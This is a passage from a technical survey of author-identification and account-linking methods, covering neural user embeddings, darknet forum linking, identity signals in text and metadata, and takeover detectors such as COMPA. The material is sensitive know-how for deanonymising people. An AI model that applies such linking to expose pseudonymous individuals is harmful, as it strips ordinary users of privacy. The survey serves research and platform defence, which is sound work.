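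Khan, Bishop, Andrews and others wanted to train on far more people. The angular-margin loss stores a centre of 512 numbers for each training user. For Andrews and Bishop's 120,601 users, that comes to nearly 62 million numbers, three times as many as the encoder has, and for a million users it would be 512 million. Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, therefore turned to the triplet loss, which needs no list even during training:

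> loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

In this formula a is an episode, p is another episode by the same account, n is one by a different account, d is the distance between two vectors, and m is again a margin. Suppose a is kettle_and_tern's first five posts and p is the next six, at a distance of 0.3, and m is 0.2. A football fan's episode at a distance of 0.9 gives a loss of zero and does not change the network. Another birdwatching nurse's episode at 0.4 gives a loss of 0.1, so training moves kettle_and_tern's two episodes closer together and the other nurse's farther away. The program looks for episodes like this nurse's, which are farther from a than p is, but by less than the margin.

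Khan and colleagues trained on 300 million Reddit posts by a million users. They varied the episode length from one post to sixteen, because a moderator may need to compare a banned account's long history with a new account's first few comments. On the 2019 test, their network beat the older one, although fewer of the test users had been in its training data (39,529 against 69,275). A more elaborate loss did only slightly better than the triplet loss, with an MRR of 0.637 against 0.634. They attributed the triplet loss's lead over the older network mainly to the larger dataset.

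Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, dropped the hour and the subreddit and used only text. Their model, known as LUAR, starts from SBERT, a language model that others had already trained to represent the meaning of sentences. It takes an excerpt of 32 tokens from each of up to sixteen posts and combines the excerpts with self-attention. In each training step the program picks 128 authors and two collections of posts by each. For a collection i and its partner j, the loss is:

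> −log [exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ)]

Each z is a vector of length 1, so the products are cosines. The sum runs over the partner and the 254 collections by other authors, which replace the class centres. With the constant τ, called the temperature, set to 0.01, a gap of 0.05 between two cosines becomes a factor of about 148 between their terms in the sum, so a collection by another author that comes almost as close as the partner produces a noticeable error.

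| Model | Training users | Right user in top eight, all inputs | Right user in top eight, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Bishop | 120,601 | 65% | 29% |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 million | 76% | 51% |
| LUAR | 1 million | not applicable | 66% |

By 2021, text alone did as well on this test as text, hour and subreddit together had done in 2019. When Rivera Soto and colleagues replaced SBERT, the pretrained language model, with convolutions and kept everything else, the score fell about nine points to 56%. Most of the gain since 2019 therefore came from the new training method and the larger dataset.

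LUAR works less well on writing unlike its training data. When trained on Reddit, it put the right Amazon reviewer in the top eight 69% of the time, against 83% for a version trained on Amazon reviews. For fan-fiction writers, it scored 42%, against 51% for a version trained on fan fiction. Transfer to Reddit was much worse, at 24% for the Amazon version and 12% for the fan-fiction version. Rivera Soto and colleagues concluded that such models are not universal. They attributed Reddit's advantage partly to its size and partly to the range of topics its users discuss, which makes topic a less reliable way to tell users apart during training.

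Anyone can download a trained version of LUAR from Hugging Face's *LUAR CRUD* page under the Apache 2.0 licence. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested LUAR on blogs, using 2,500 pairs of texts by the same author and 2,500 by different authors. With one post on each side, a same-author pair had a higher similarity score than a different-author pair 76% of the time, a measure called AUC. With five posts on each side, the figure was 96%. Texts by different authors still had an average similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for texts by the same author, so an analyst who assumed that unrelated people score near zero would find many false matches.

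### Following people between darknet forums

Users of illegal markets on the darknet, which people reach through anonymising software such as Tor, have to move whenever a market shuts down. Kulatilleke and colleagues put a market's average life at about eight months. *SYSML* (Maneriker, He and Parthasarathy, 2021) adapted Andrews and Bishop's method to the forums of four such markets: Black Market Reloaded, Agora, Silk Road and Silk Road 2.0. It used episodes of up to five posts, and the day of the week instead of the hour because some forums recorded only dates. A graph of who posted in which thread and subforum supplied the context. The attention layers received no information about the order of posts, so shuffling an episode would leave the episode's vector unchanged.

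An analyst can't compare vectors from separately trained networks, because nothing makes the numbers in one correspond to those in another. Maneriker and colleagues therefore trained on all four forums at once, sharing the part of the network that processes text. To align the forums, they looked for accounts that had posted the same PGP key, a public key that lets others send its owner encrypted messages. People also pass on the keys of well-known sellers, so the researchers checked the pairs by hand. This left about 100 reliable labels, including 33 pairs of accounts belonging to the same person.

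Kulatilleke and colleagues kept this network but changed the loss to half ordinary softmax and half a penalty. The penalty is computed by averaging each author's episodes in the current batch (the examples processed in one training step), and it increases when different authors' averages point in similar directions. The researchers preferred this to tightening each user's cluster, which could do harm when labels are unreliable because people use several names. But their loss still pushes apart two usernames that belong to one person, unless someone has identified the pair beforehand.

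The table gives the MRR for five-post episodes. A correct answer here is another episode by the same username on the same forum.

| Forum | Users in test | Andrews and Bishop's method | SYSML | NBC-Softmax, batch of 256 | NBC-Softmax, batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Market Reloaded | 931 | 0.283 | 0.438 | 0.485 | 0.651 |
| Agora | 4,209 | 0.127 | 0.303 | 0.349 | 0.389 |
| Silk Road 2.0 | 6,580 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.340 | 0.347 |
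| Silk Road | 8,865 | 0.118 | 0.227 | 0.264 | 0.294 |

Kulatilleke and colleagues report a gain of up to 49% over SYSML. They got that figure on Black Market Reloaded, the smallest forum, with a batch size eight times SYSML's. With equal batch sizes, the gain on that forum is 11%.

The angular margin, which had helped so much on Reddit, did not help on the darknet forums. Maneriker and colleagues tried several losses on five-post episodes, and plain softmax did best on three of the four forums. The best loss evidently depends on the data, and the darknet forums had thousands of training users at most, compared with more than 120,000 on Reddit.

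These scores don't measure how well the networks recognise the same person on different forums, because Maneriker and colleagues had too few confirmed cases. They instead checked the four strongest cross-forum matches among the 200 most frequent posters. All four were genuine and none was among the 33 known pairs, but in three the person had kept the same username, so an investigator could have found them without a neural network. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, a 2026 thesis on linking the accounts of possible traffickers, describes extending the training to pictures, so that a familiar room or watermark in an advertisement could help link accounts, as a recurring phrase can.

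### The strongest embeddings of 2025 and 2026

LUAR was still among the best authorship embeddings five years after its release, when *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. In the table, retrieval means finding an author's other texts in a large pool and is scored by MRR. Verification is scored by AUC.

| Model | Main training signal | Retrieval | Verification |
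|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | Same or different author, Reddit | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| LUAR-MUD | Same or different author, the million users of Khan and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| STAR | Same or different author, several kinds of site | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| MSR | Same or different author, many languages, some content words hidden | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | General text, no author labels | 0.63 | 0.73 |
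| StyleDistance | Artificial examples that separate style from topic | 0.50 | 0.70 |

StyleDistance did best on tests that reward matching style and ignoring content, so no model scored best on every test. General-purpose embeddings did badly at retrieval. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the top models for matching texts by meaning, scored only 0.35.

Rivera Soto led the work on both LUAR and this benchmark, but other comparisons also favour LUAR. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) tested seven neural models and found LUAR best on Reddit and Amazon and competitive on fan fiction. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six style embeddings, and LUAR-MUD stood out on AUC.

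The strongest challenger is EAVAE, from *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026). Man, Pham and colleagues built its style encoder from a large language model and trained it on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. They then trained separate encoders for style and content to keep topic out of the style vector. On Amazon reviews, EAVAE ranked the right author in its top eight 99% of the time, against 95.7% for LUAR. On fan fiction, both did so 66.2% of the time, and EAVAE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.61 against LUAR's 0.60. EAVAE is the better model on these tests, but the margin is small given how much more complex it is.

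Large language models can also compare texts directly, without embeddings. On a small retrieval task, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that LUAR-CRUD ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and used less than 1/750 of the computation. Stronger language models have appeared since, so the difference in accuracy may not last.

Scores drop sharply when the texts are short and varied. For *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) collected 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages, with about half of the documents between 11 and 100 tokens long. They ran 47 neural models on these texts without further training. In a retrieval test with 21,808 candidate texts, the best model, multilingual-e5-large, placed a text by the right author in its top five for 25.8% of queries. A method that counts short sequences of letters did so for 19.7%.

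A different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was best at verification, with an AUC of 0.968. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it accepted 7.6% of different-author pairs and rejected 7.6% of same-author pairs. In a search through all 21,808 candidates, the same threshold would accept about 1,650 wrong users. Training on the same platform as the test posts also helps with verification. In *GerAV* (2026), which covers German posts, the language model Gemma 3 scored 0.11 higher in F1 on tweets after training on Twitter than after training on Reddit.

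These embeddings all reduce a text to a single vector before comparing it with others, and some evidence suggests that this loses a lot of information about the author. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes an alternative called late interaction, which keeps a vector for every token, finds the closest match for each one in the other text, and adds up the similarities. A version that needs less computation does the same with averages over short runs of tokens. Wang reports an experiment by Kulumba and colleagues in which two models had the same starting network, training data and loss and differed only in how they scored a pair of texts. The model that averaged everything into one vector ranked the right author in its top 20 for 12% of queries, compared with 50% for the model that compared short runs of tokens. Late interaction takes more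 storage and makes searches slower, because a platform would have to keep and search many vectors for each user instead of one.

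## Which signals carry identity: topic, style, timing and metadata

A network might give two episodes similar vectors because of the two dots, the birdwatching, the early mornings or some mixture, and researchers can't tell which from the 512 numbers. They find out by removing signals and measuring how much worse the search gets, as Andrews and Bishop did with their search for one Reddit user among 111,396.

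| Input to the network | Right user first | Right user in top eight | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 15% | 29% | 88 |
| Subreddits alone | 15% | 30% | 64 |
| Text and subreddits | 41% | 61% | 3 |
| Text, subreddits and hour | 44% | 65% | 2 |

The list of communities where people posted worked as well for identifying them as the words they wrote there. Using both together worked nearly three times as well as using either alone.

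Traits that are fairly common on their own can identify a user in combination, because each one narrows the group that shares the others. Suppose that one user in 100 posts in Birdwatching, one in 50 in Nursing and one in 20 in Baking. If the three interests are unrelated, one user in 100,000 posts in all three, or ten people on a platform of a million. If only one person in 30 types two dots, the owner of kettle_and_tern is probably the only one left.

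Signals narrow the pool of candidates less when they overlap. The ferry and the redshank both suggest the coast, so each adds less once the other is known. Overlap also appears in the Reddit results. Text alone narrowed the pool to about one user in 1,270 in a typical search, and subreddits alone to about one in 1,740. If the two were independent, combining them would usually leave only the right user. Instead, the right user's median rank with both signals was 3, presumably because people who write about waders tend to do so in birdwatching communities.

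The hour of posting added only three points on Reddit and almost nothing on Twitter, where the right user ranked first 7.7% of the time with text alone and 7.8% with text and hour. Timing may be more useful over a longer history. *Digital Stylometry* (Vosoughi, Zhou and Roy, 2016) matched the Twitter and Facebook accounts of 5,612 people from a year of posts, representing each posting time by its month, day of the month, weekday and hour. Timing alone found the right account 10% of the time, words alone 27%, and both together 31%. The posts on both sites came from the same twelve months, so a holiday could have shown up in both accounts. Timing would probably help less for accounts active in different years.

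*User characterization for online social networks* (2016) describes a test with up to 1,000 users in which posting times were better than writing style for matching aliases, and combining the two again worked best.

### Style or subject matter

Stylometry means identifying authors by measurable writing habits. It works best if habits such as punctuation and the use of small grammatical words stay the same when the subject changes. Training a model to match posts to account names does not single out such habits, because if a user always writes about waders, the subject may be the easiest way to recognise them.

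Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested how much the text-only model LUAR depends on style. They hid every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb in the training posts, about 44% of the words on Reddit, and then tested the model on ordinary posts. Hiding these words would leave little more than "the", "and", "it" and "another" in kettle_and_tern's advice about wet dough.

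The scores fell only slightly. In a variant that hid the same share of words but chose those most distinctive of each document, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.360 to 0.345 on Reddit and from 0.559 to 0.434 on the Chinese platform Weibo. A neural network can therefore learn to recognise people with most of the content words hidden, but it might still rely on those words when they are visible.

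Their next test addressed that possibility with a model trained on ordinary posts. A program paraphrased the query posts, and the researchers kept the half of each episode whose meaning had survived best. On Reddit, LUAR's score fell by about nine tenths, from 0.263 to 0.026, while the score of SBERT, which represents meaning, fell only from 0.043 to 0.026. If LUAR relied mainly on subject matter, it should have lost much less. A paraphrase may also lose some of the topic, for example by replacing "dunlin" with "bird", but Wang and colleagues found almost no link between how well a paraphrase kept the meaning and how far the right user fell in the ranking.

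The drop was larger for models trained on more people: 0.169 with about 100,000 training authors, 0.237 with a million and 0.261 with five million. But all three models lost about 90% of their score, so the larger drops reflect higher starting scores rather than a loss of robustness with scale, a possibility raised in Wang's survey.

Other experiments in the survey found a much heavier dependence on topic. Wegmann and colleagues trained a Reddit model to decide whether two texts had the same author. Its AUC was 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data and 0.58 when they came from the same conversation, where topic no longer separated people. They also gave models a text and two alternatives, one matching its style and the other its content. The ordinary model chose the style match 24% of the time. A model trained on different-author pairs from the same conversation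 chose it 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues controlled content more strictly by using parallel translations of the Bible. A classifier trained on data where content predicted the right label scored 94.9% when tested with that link intact and 55.3% when they broke it. Guessing would score 50%. A model trained on data where content couldn't help scored 87.4% and 86.7% under the same two conditions. The first classifier could also have used style, but it could succeed in training without learning much of it. A user embedding probably holds both style and topic, in proportions that depend on which pairs of authors the network had to separate in training.

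### A good lead and a bad proof

Topic can help an investigator but mislead anyone who claims to know who wrote a text. Suppose a newspaper prints an unsigned letter about missed breaks on a hospital ward, and an embedding scores the letter close to kettle_and_tern. If one platform user in 10,000 writes about night shifts, breaks and the pay ballot, the match rules out nearly everybody on the platform and gives an investigator a short list to check.

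But the letter probably came from someone on the ward, and all forty nurses there talk about breaks and the ballot, so its subject gives no reason to suspect the owner of kettle_and_tern more than anyone else. If the letter had the two dots and missing apostrophes, and few of the other nurses wrote that way, its style would give a reason. A fair test would compare the letter with other nurses' writing about the same ballot, much as Wegmann and colleagues compared people within one conversation.

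Topic is sometimes legitimate evidence of identity. Wang and colleagues note that an author who discusses only a narrow range of subjects on a particular forum may be easy to tell apart by those subjects. Whether topic is legitimate evidence depends on who else could have written the text.

### Moving between topics, genres and platforms

Domain shift is a change between a person's known writing and the text in question, such as a new topic, genre or platform. Wang's survey concludes that no feature of writing is independent of topic by itself, because independence also depends on how a system encodes the feature and compares texts, and on which texts researchers use to test it. Even small grammatical words can vary with the subject, as four of ten frequent ones did in articles by two Greek newspaper writers.

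A change of genre can reduce the accuracy of authorship identification more than a change of topic. In one study, 21 students wrote in six genres on six topics. A program trained on five of the topics correctly identified who wrote texts on the sixth 94% of the time, but its accuracy on an unseen genre was 82%. Informal posts are harder still. Halvani and colleagues tested twelve verification methods on Reddit texts with mismatched topics, and the best scored 0.533, close to guessing.

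Writing style also varies with device and platform. Overdorf and Greenstadt found that an author's mobile and desktop tweets differed about 1.4 times as much as the author's mobile tweets differed from one another, and that changing platform had a far larger effect. If the owner of kettle_and_tern also wrote long reviews of bird guides on a laptop, an analyst comparing them with the phone posts could easily miss the connection.

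Punctuation and the beginnings and endings of words have remained relatively useful for identifying authors when the topic changes. The same was true of emoji habits in a study of 4,697 Reddit users. A classical set of features verified authorship with 87.3% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for emoji alone. When tested on different subreddits, accuracy fell by 26.6 points with the classical features but hardly changed with emoji. The study covered only emoji users on one platform.

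Removing topical words does not reliably improve author recognition. It has helped simple models that count words or letter sequences, but it made several learned embeddings worse. In one retrieval test, a fixed rule that hid words by their part of speech cut the share of searches with a correct match in the top eight from 22.6% to 19.1%, while a trained mask raised it to 24.7%. A fixed rule may remove a writer's favourite words along with the topic. Collecting reference texts on several topics is safer. It improved recognition on new topics even when researchers held the number of texts constant.

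### Sequences of actions

Some methods ignore what people write. Digital DNA, the bot-detection method compared earlier with the BiLSTM, assigns a letter to each tweet: A for an original, T for a reply and C for a retweet (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2016, *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*). By the same rule, kettle_and_tern's twelve posts become ATACATTATCAA. A stranger whose string is CCATTAAATC shares the run CATTA, so the pair's similarity score is 5, the length of the longest common run.

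With three letters there are only 243 possible runs of five, so a match that short is not evidence that accounts are bots. A Twitter timeline gives up to 3,200 letters, and 400 of the bots that retweeted the Italian politician had a run of 774 in common. To detect bots in a mixed group, the program finds the longest run shared by any two accounts, then by any three, and so on. The length drops steeply at the point where the group has to include real people, and the program flags the accounts before that point.

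Accounts had to be compared in groups because each bot looked normal alone. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017) describes bots with stolen photos, thousands of followers and a few tweets a day, mostly quotations. They were detectable because they all retweeted the same politician within minutes of every post, whereas genuine accounts had little or nothing in common. Digital DNA therefore catches accounts that behave too much alike to be separate people. These tests did not address whether one person's string resembles that person's own string a year later.

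The letters also leave out the rhythm of posting. BLOC, a later scheme described in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), adds symbols for pauses and kinds of content. It writes a reply, a post and a repost with long pauses between them as p.T.r. Both schemes are still in use. *Beyond Content* (2026), for example, applied them to Reddit as baselines.

### The numbers attached to a tweet

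Perez, Musolesi and Stringhini (2018), in *You Are Your Metadata*, tested whether a program could identify which account had sent a tweet without reading its text. They collected about 151 million tweets from October 2015 to January 2016 and kept the users with more than 200. Of the roughly 144 fields that came with each tweet, they used 14, including the number of followers and the time the account was created. In each run, they took 200 tweets from each of a random set of users, trained the program on 70% of the tweets and had it assign the other 30% to accounts.

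| Fields used, with 10,000 users | Tweets assigned to the right account |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts followed | 24% |
| The same, plus number of followers | 81% |
| The same, plus number of tweets liked | 94% |
| Day, minute and second of the account's creation | 96.7% |

Guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. The first three rows come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and again show how quickly weak signals add up. The last row comes from a nearest-neighbour search, which picks the account with the most similar tweet.

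The paper's headline result, 96.7%, is the least surprising. Every tweet an account sends carries the same account creation time, and the full timestamp identified accounts 99.98% of the time. The 94% result is more interesting because it uses only counts that change. But Perez and colleagues split the tweets at random rather than by date, so many test tweets would have had a training tweet from the same account at nearly the same time, with nearly the same counts. Matching tweets to accounts across a gap of several months would be harder.

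These numbers also describe the account rather than the person. If the owner of kettle_and_tern opened a second account, it would have its own creation time and start with no followers. The method could restore usernames to a dataset released without them, or recognise an account that had changed its name, but it couldn't link the owner's two accounts.

Perez and colleagues then tested whether rounding numbers in the training data would protect users. They changed 1,592 to 1,600 and 31 to 30, for example, and increased the share of rounded values in steps of 10%. With 1,000 users and 60% of the data rounded, the program could still classify users with more than 95% accuracy. Protection became significant only when they rounded everything, probably because a few exact values for each user are enough for a match. Logistic regression, however, performed much worse with only 20% of the data rounded.

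### Posting hours and time zones

The time of a tweet was one of the weakest fields for identifying an account. It carried 1.8 bits of information, compared with 13.1 for the follower count. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one account in 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. Posting times can still hint at where a person lives, because the hours when they rarely post suggest when they sleep, and therefore their time zone.

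*Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory, 2026) infers the time zones of whole communities from hourly comment counts. When tested on subreddits about particular places, a simple rule that assumes the quietest time of day is 4 a.m. local time was accurate to within an hour on average. If a community is quietest at 09:00 UTC, the rule places it at UTC−5, New York's winter time.

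The same reasoning applies to one person, but there is much less data and it is noisier. Della Negra and colleagues cite models that estimate individual bedtimes on Reddit and sleep times on Twitter. They also cite La Morgia and colleagues, who inferred the time zones of dark-web forum users, though their evaluation was limited and qualitative and covered only four forums.

All eleven genuine posts from kettle_and_tern fall between 07:38 and 14:20 UTC, so the middle of the account's quiet period is about 23:00. The 4 a.m. rule would therefore place the owner in Pakistan's time zone, which is five hours too far east if they live in Britain, where clocks show UTC in early March. Night shifts, insomnia or scheduled posts could cause this kind of error. Even a correct time zone leaves millions of candidates, so it helps mainly by ruling people out.

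### Which habits last

Signals go out of date at different speeds. An account's creation time never changes, while its follower count may change within the hour. Posting hours can shift with a new job or a baby, and interests also change over time.

Writing style also changes, though more slowly. In a German benchmark cited in Wang's survey, the F1 for verifying who wrote reviews was 0.900 when the texts were up to a year apart and 0.690 when they were nine to ten years apart. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, the average probability a program gave to the right author fell from 0.949 for books published within a year of each other to 0.811 for books fifteen years apart.

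These tests score whole systems, so they don't show which habits faded. Evidence on particular habits covers shorter periods. Six White House press secretaries kept their favourite expressions for at least a year or two, although they all did the same job. When 18 writers summarised the same text twice, thirty days apart, each repeated at least one short sequence of characters that nobody else used. The researchers still thought individuality lay mainly in combinations of common grammatical constructions. These should be harder to lose than one odd spelling, although a month is too short to prove it.

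People also change at different rates. A model fitted to changes in the grammar of 22 American authors could date texts by those authors and their close contemporaries to within about four to six years, but it did much worse on other writers. A single correction for age is therefore unlikely to work for everyone.

Software can suddenly remove a habit from someone's writing. In one test on blogs, an ordinary grammar corrector lowered LUAR's accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the owner of kettle_and_tern bought a phone that inserted apostrophes, the account would lose one of its most reliable marks, though its posts would still be about birdwatching. For an account with ten years of posts, it may therefore be better to compare a new text with the latest year than with the whole archive.

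## Detecting account takeovers from a change in behaviour

After a takeover, an account's posting history contains posts by two people. Most takeover detectors build a profile from the account's past posts, score each new post by how far it departs from the profile, raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold, and add accepted posts to the profile so that it keeps up with changes in the owner's habits.

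A platform can delete a fake account that a spammer has created, but a hijacked account, which researchers call compromised, still belongs to somebody. The platform has to warn the owner, reset the password and help them back in (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, *COMPA*, 2013). It also needs to act quickly. *Identifying Compromised Accounts on Social Media Using Statistical Text Analysis* (Seyler, Li and Zhai, 2018) cites findings that 60% of takeovers last a whole day and that 21% of victims leave the platform.

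### How COMPA scores a post

COMPA's profile of an account is a set of tallies, one for each habit. COMPA scores the app, hour and language of each post from 0 to 1. A value the account has never used scores 1, a value whose count is at least the tally's average scores 0, and anything in between scores 1 minus its share of past posts. Egele and colleagues give the example of a user with twelve messages in English and nine in German, an average of 10.5 per language. A new English message scores 0, a Russian one scores 1, and a German one scores 1 − 9/21, or 0.57. For hours, COMPA first averages each count with those of the hours on either side, so a post just outside someone's usual hour does not look strange.

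Links, hashtags and mentions of other people are optional, so COMPA scores them differently from features that every message has. For example, a link to a website the user has linked to before scores 0. A link to a new website scores the share of the user's past messages that had no link, so a link is most suspicious when it comes from someone who never posts any.

The final score is a weighted sum. A learning program set the weights for Twitter from 5,236 labelled tweets, 94 of them malicious. With those weights, post 12, the advertisement on the kettle_and_tern account, scores as follows.

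| Habit | Weight | Post 12 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 3.3 | Never used before: 1 | 3.3 |
| People addressed | 1.4 | Nobody: 0 | 0 |
| Websites linked to | 0.96 | No link: 0 | 0 |
| Hour | 0.88 | No earlier posts near 03:00: 1 | 0.88 |
| Language | 0.58 | English, as usual: 0 | 0 |
| Topic, from hashtags | 0.39 | No hashtag: 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7.51 | | 4.18 |

About four fifths of the score comes from the app, and the rest comes from the hour. The capital letters, the exclamation marks and the promise of doubled savings contribute nothing, because COMPA checks only the language and hashtags of the text. If the owner bought a new phone and posted from its app on a sleepless night, that post would also score 4.18. An outsider rebuilding COMPA on X would lose the app feature, which carries 44% of the total weight.

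### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a platform has one million accounts and intruders take over 100 of them in a day. A detector that catches 99% of takeovers and wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. To raise about as many true alarms as false ones, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one genuine account in 10,000.

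COMPA on its own is much further from that than the detector in the example. Egele and colleagues compared 64,368 tweets by randomly chosen users with their senders' profiles, and 2,606 (4%) did not fit. A few may have been sent by intruders, but most probably came from ordinary users doing something new. Egele and colleagues considered the rate far too high for practical use.

They solved the problem by looking for the same change in many accounts at once. Criminals who hijack ordinary accounts usually want to reach many people, so they send similar messages from many of them. COMPA collects the tweets from one hour and groups any that share four consecutive words, or that link to the same address once the program has removed the part after the question mark. It then checks what share of each group breaks the senders' profiles. The share needed for an alarm falls as the group grows:

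> th(n) = max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n)

Here n is the number of messages in the group.

| Similar messages in an hour | Share that must break the profile | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | more than 77% | 8 |
| 30 | more than 67% | 21 |
| 100 | more than 32% | 33 |
| 200 | more than 10% | 21 |

If ordinary posts broke their profiles 4% of the time, independently of one another, eight breaks in a group of ten would occur by chance less than once in three billion groups. But the breaks are not always independent. Apps such as Foursquare post near-identical messages for their users, and these can break each new user's profile because the account has not used the app before. COMPA therefore disregards groups of messages from apps that many accounts had used over a long period before the first suspicious message. On Facebook, Egele and colleagues also had to remove six popular apps by hand, including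 the game Mafia Wars.

The researchers ran COMPA on 1.4 billion tweets from May to August 2011, and it flagged 383,613 accounts as compromised. Grouping by wording accounted for 343,229 of these, and the researchers' own check found that 12,382 of them (3.6%) were false alarms. About 96 in 100 of the alarms based on wording were therefore right, compared with one in 100 in the worked example.

In this form, however, COMPA can't detect an intruder who posts a single message from a single account. It needed at least ten similar messages an hour to detect a campaign, and because Egele and colleagues received only a tenth of all tweets, that means roughly a hundred an hour across Twitter. If kettle_and_tern were the only account to post the savings advertisement, COMPA would not flag it.

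### Newsrooms and brands

A single message from a well-known account can do great damage. On 23 April 2013, intruders used the Associated Press account to report falsely that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 share index briefly fell 1%, equivalent to 136 billion dollars. The agency normally posted through a publishing tool called SocialFlow and linked to a full story, but this tweet came through Twitter's website and had no such link.

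Egele and colleagues argued that popular news and company accounts behave consistently enough for COMPA to detect a takeover without grouping. They checked the latest 100 tweets from each of 78 such accounts, and 28 had no tweet that broke the account's profile. The Guardian had the most violations, with 47, probably because several people with different habits ran the account.

COMPA also detected the Associated Press attack and three others, on Fox News, Skype and Yahoo News. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had set the threshold so that it would catch those four. A better test came in July 2013, when the account of the restaurant chain Chipotle sent twelve bizarre tweets. News sites reported a hack, but COMPA raised no alarm because the tweets came from the usual app and differed from the account's profile only in that they mentioned no other users. Three days later the company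 admitted that it had staged the hack for publicity. COMPA was right not to raise an alarm, but it would presumably also have missed a disgruntled employee using the same app.

### Learning from tweets that hackers sent

In *Detecting Hacked Twitter Accounts based on Behavioural Change* (2017), Nauta, Habib and van Keulen tried to judge tweets one at a time. They searched Dutch tweets for phrases meaning "I was hacked" and identified 37 hacked users, whose intruders had sent 983 tweets. For comparison, they randomly chose 67 other users. They built each profile mainly from the oldest 90% of the user's own tweets and added a random fifth of the rest so that the profile would reflect a recently bought phone.

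Nauta and colleagues took most of their measurements from COMPA's scoring rules and added others, such as the number of tweets sent that day. They replaced the fixed weights with a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions learned from examples. The tree caught 973 of the 983 hacked tweets and wrongly flagged 14 of 2,715 genuine ones. Using language alone, it misclassified 351 tweets. Adding links reduced the errors to 100, and adding the app used to post reduced them to 37.

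To see whether the profiles mattered, Nauta and colleagues trained a second tree on raw values, such as "English", instead of departures from the user's habits. It missed 38 hacked tweets, compared with 10 for the first tree, and wrongly flagged 31 genuine ones, compared with 14. The profiles helped, but the tree without them still caught 96% of the hacked tweets, which suggests that many were obvious spam, such as English slimming advertisements on Dutch accounts.

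The labelling inflates the scores further. The researchers decided by hand which tweets a hacker had sent, partly by looking for a change of language or app, so the tree scored well partly by detecting the same changes. An intruder who wrote in Dutch from the owner's usual app was less likely to be labelled, and one the owner never noticed could not be labelled at all.

### Neural detectors

Neural networks can use the wording of posts, which COMPA leaves out. In 2018, Karimi and colleagues published a detector that turns an account's posts into vectors and passes them in order through an LSTM, the gated recurrent network described earlier. According to Seyler and colleagues, the LSTM is meant to capture how posts depend on one another over time, so that the detector can learn which breaks in the sequence point to an intruder.

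The detector's published scores are hard to interpret because its designers tested it on artificially balanced data, with as many compromised accounts as genuine ones. *Textual Analysis and Timely Detection of Suspended Social Media Accounts* (Seyler, Tan and colleagues, 2021) lists it among several detectors tested this way. In the same study, which covered accounts that Twitter suspended for any reason, LSTMs did worse than convolutional networks, which Andrews and Bishop used to process text.

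VanDam (2019), in *Learning Algorithms for Detecting Disinformation on Social Media*, built two neural detectors. One of them, CADET, needs no labelled examples. It compresses an account's words, apps, posting times and locations into one short vector and uses this to find unusual accounts. It outperformed COMPA and other methods only among the 1% of accounts it ranked as most suspicious, which may be enough for a platform whose staff can check only a few accounts.

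VanDam's second detector, CAUTE, judges single posts. One network predicts the user's vector from the post, another predicts the post's vector from the user, and a classifier examines the errors in both predictions. COMPA identified most hijacked accounts from the first tweet but also flagged many genuine ones, whereas CAUTE took up to ten tweets and raised far fewer false alarms. Ten scam posts can reach many followers, so a platform might ask for a password when COMPA flags an account and lock the account when CAUTE does.

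Real takeovers are hard to collect, and Seyler and colleagues simulated them instead in 2018. They took 99,912 Twitter accounts, and in half of them replaced a run of tweets with a run from someone else's account. Their program picks a random stretch of an account's history and compares its word frequencies P with the word frequencies Q of everything else, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

> D(P, Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

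The sum runs over all the words, and D is 0 when the two sets of frequencies are the same. For example, if the program sorted words only into "money" and "other", and half the words in one stretch were about money compared with a tenth in the rest of the account, D would be 0.51. The program calculates D for 50 random stretches, and a classifier uses the largest, smallest and average values and their spread. When intruders had written half of a hijacked account's tweets, precision was 0.90 and recall 0.68. Detecting an intruder at that point would be very late, and the researchers treated smaller shares as harder cases.

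In *A Machine Learning Based Language Model to Identify Compromised Users*, Phan (2018) learned word vectors from 810,000 Reuters news stories, then trained a small non-recurrent network to tell Twitter users apart by their tweets. The network identified the right author 84% of the time among five users and 76% among ten. In a journal version, *User identification via neural network based language models*, Phan and Zincir-Heywood (2019) concluded that such a model can identify users in new datasets with few false alarms.

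That conclusion does not carry over to takeovers. Phan's false-alarm rates, 4% for five users and 2.7% for ten, measure how often the network credits a user with somebody else's tweet, which in a takeover would mean missing the intruder. A false alarm would be the owner's own tweet credited to somebody else, which happened 16% of the time with five users and 24% with ten. The network also had to attribute each tweet to one of the users it was trained on, and a real intruder would not be among them.

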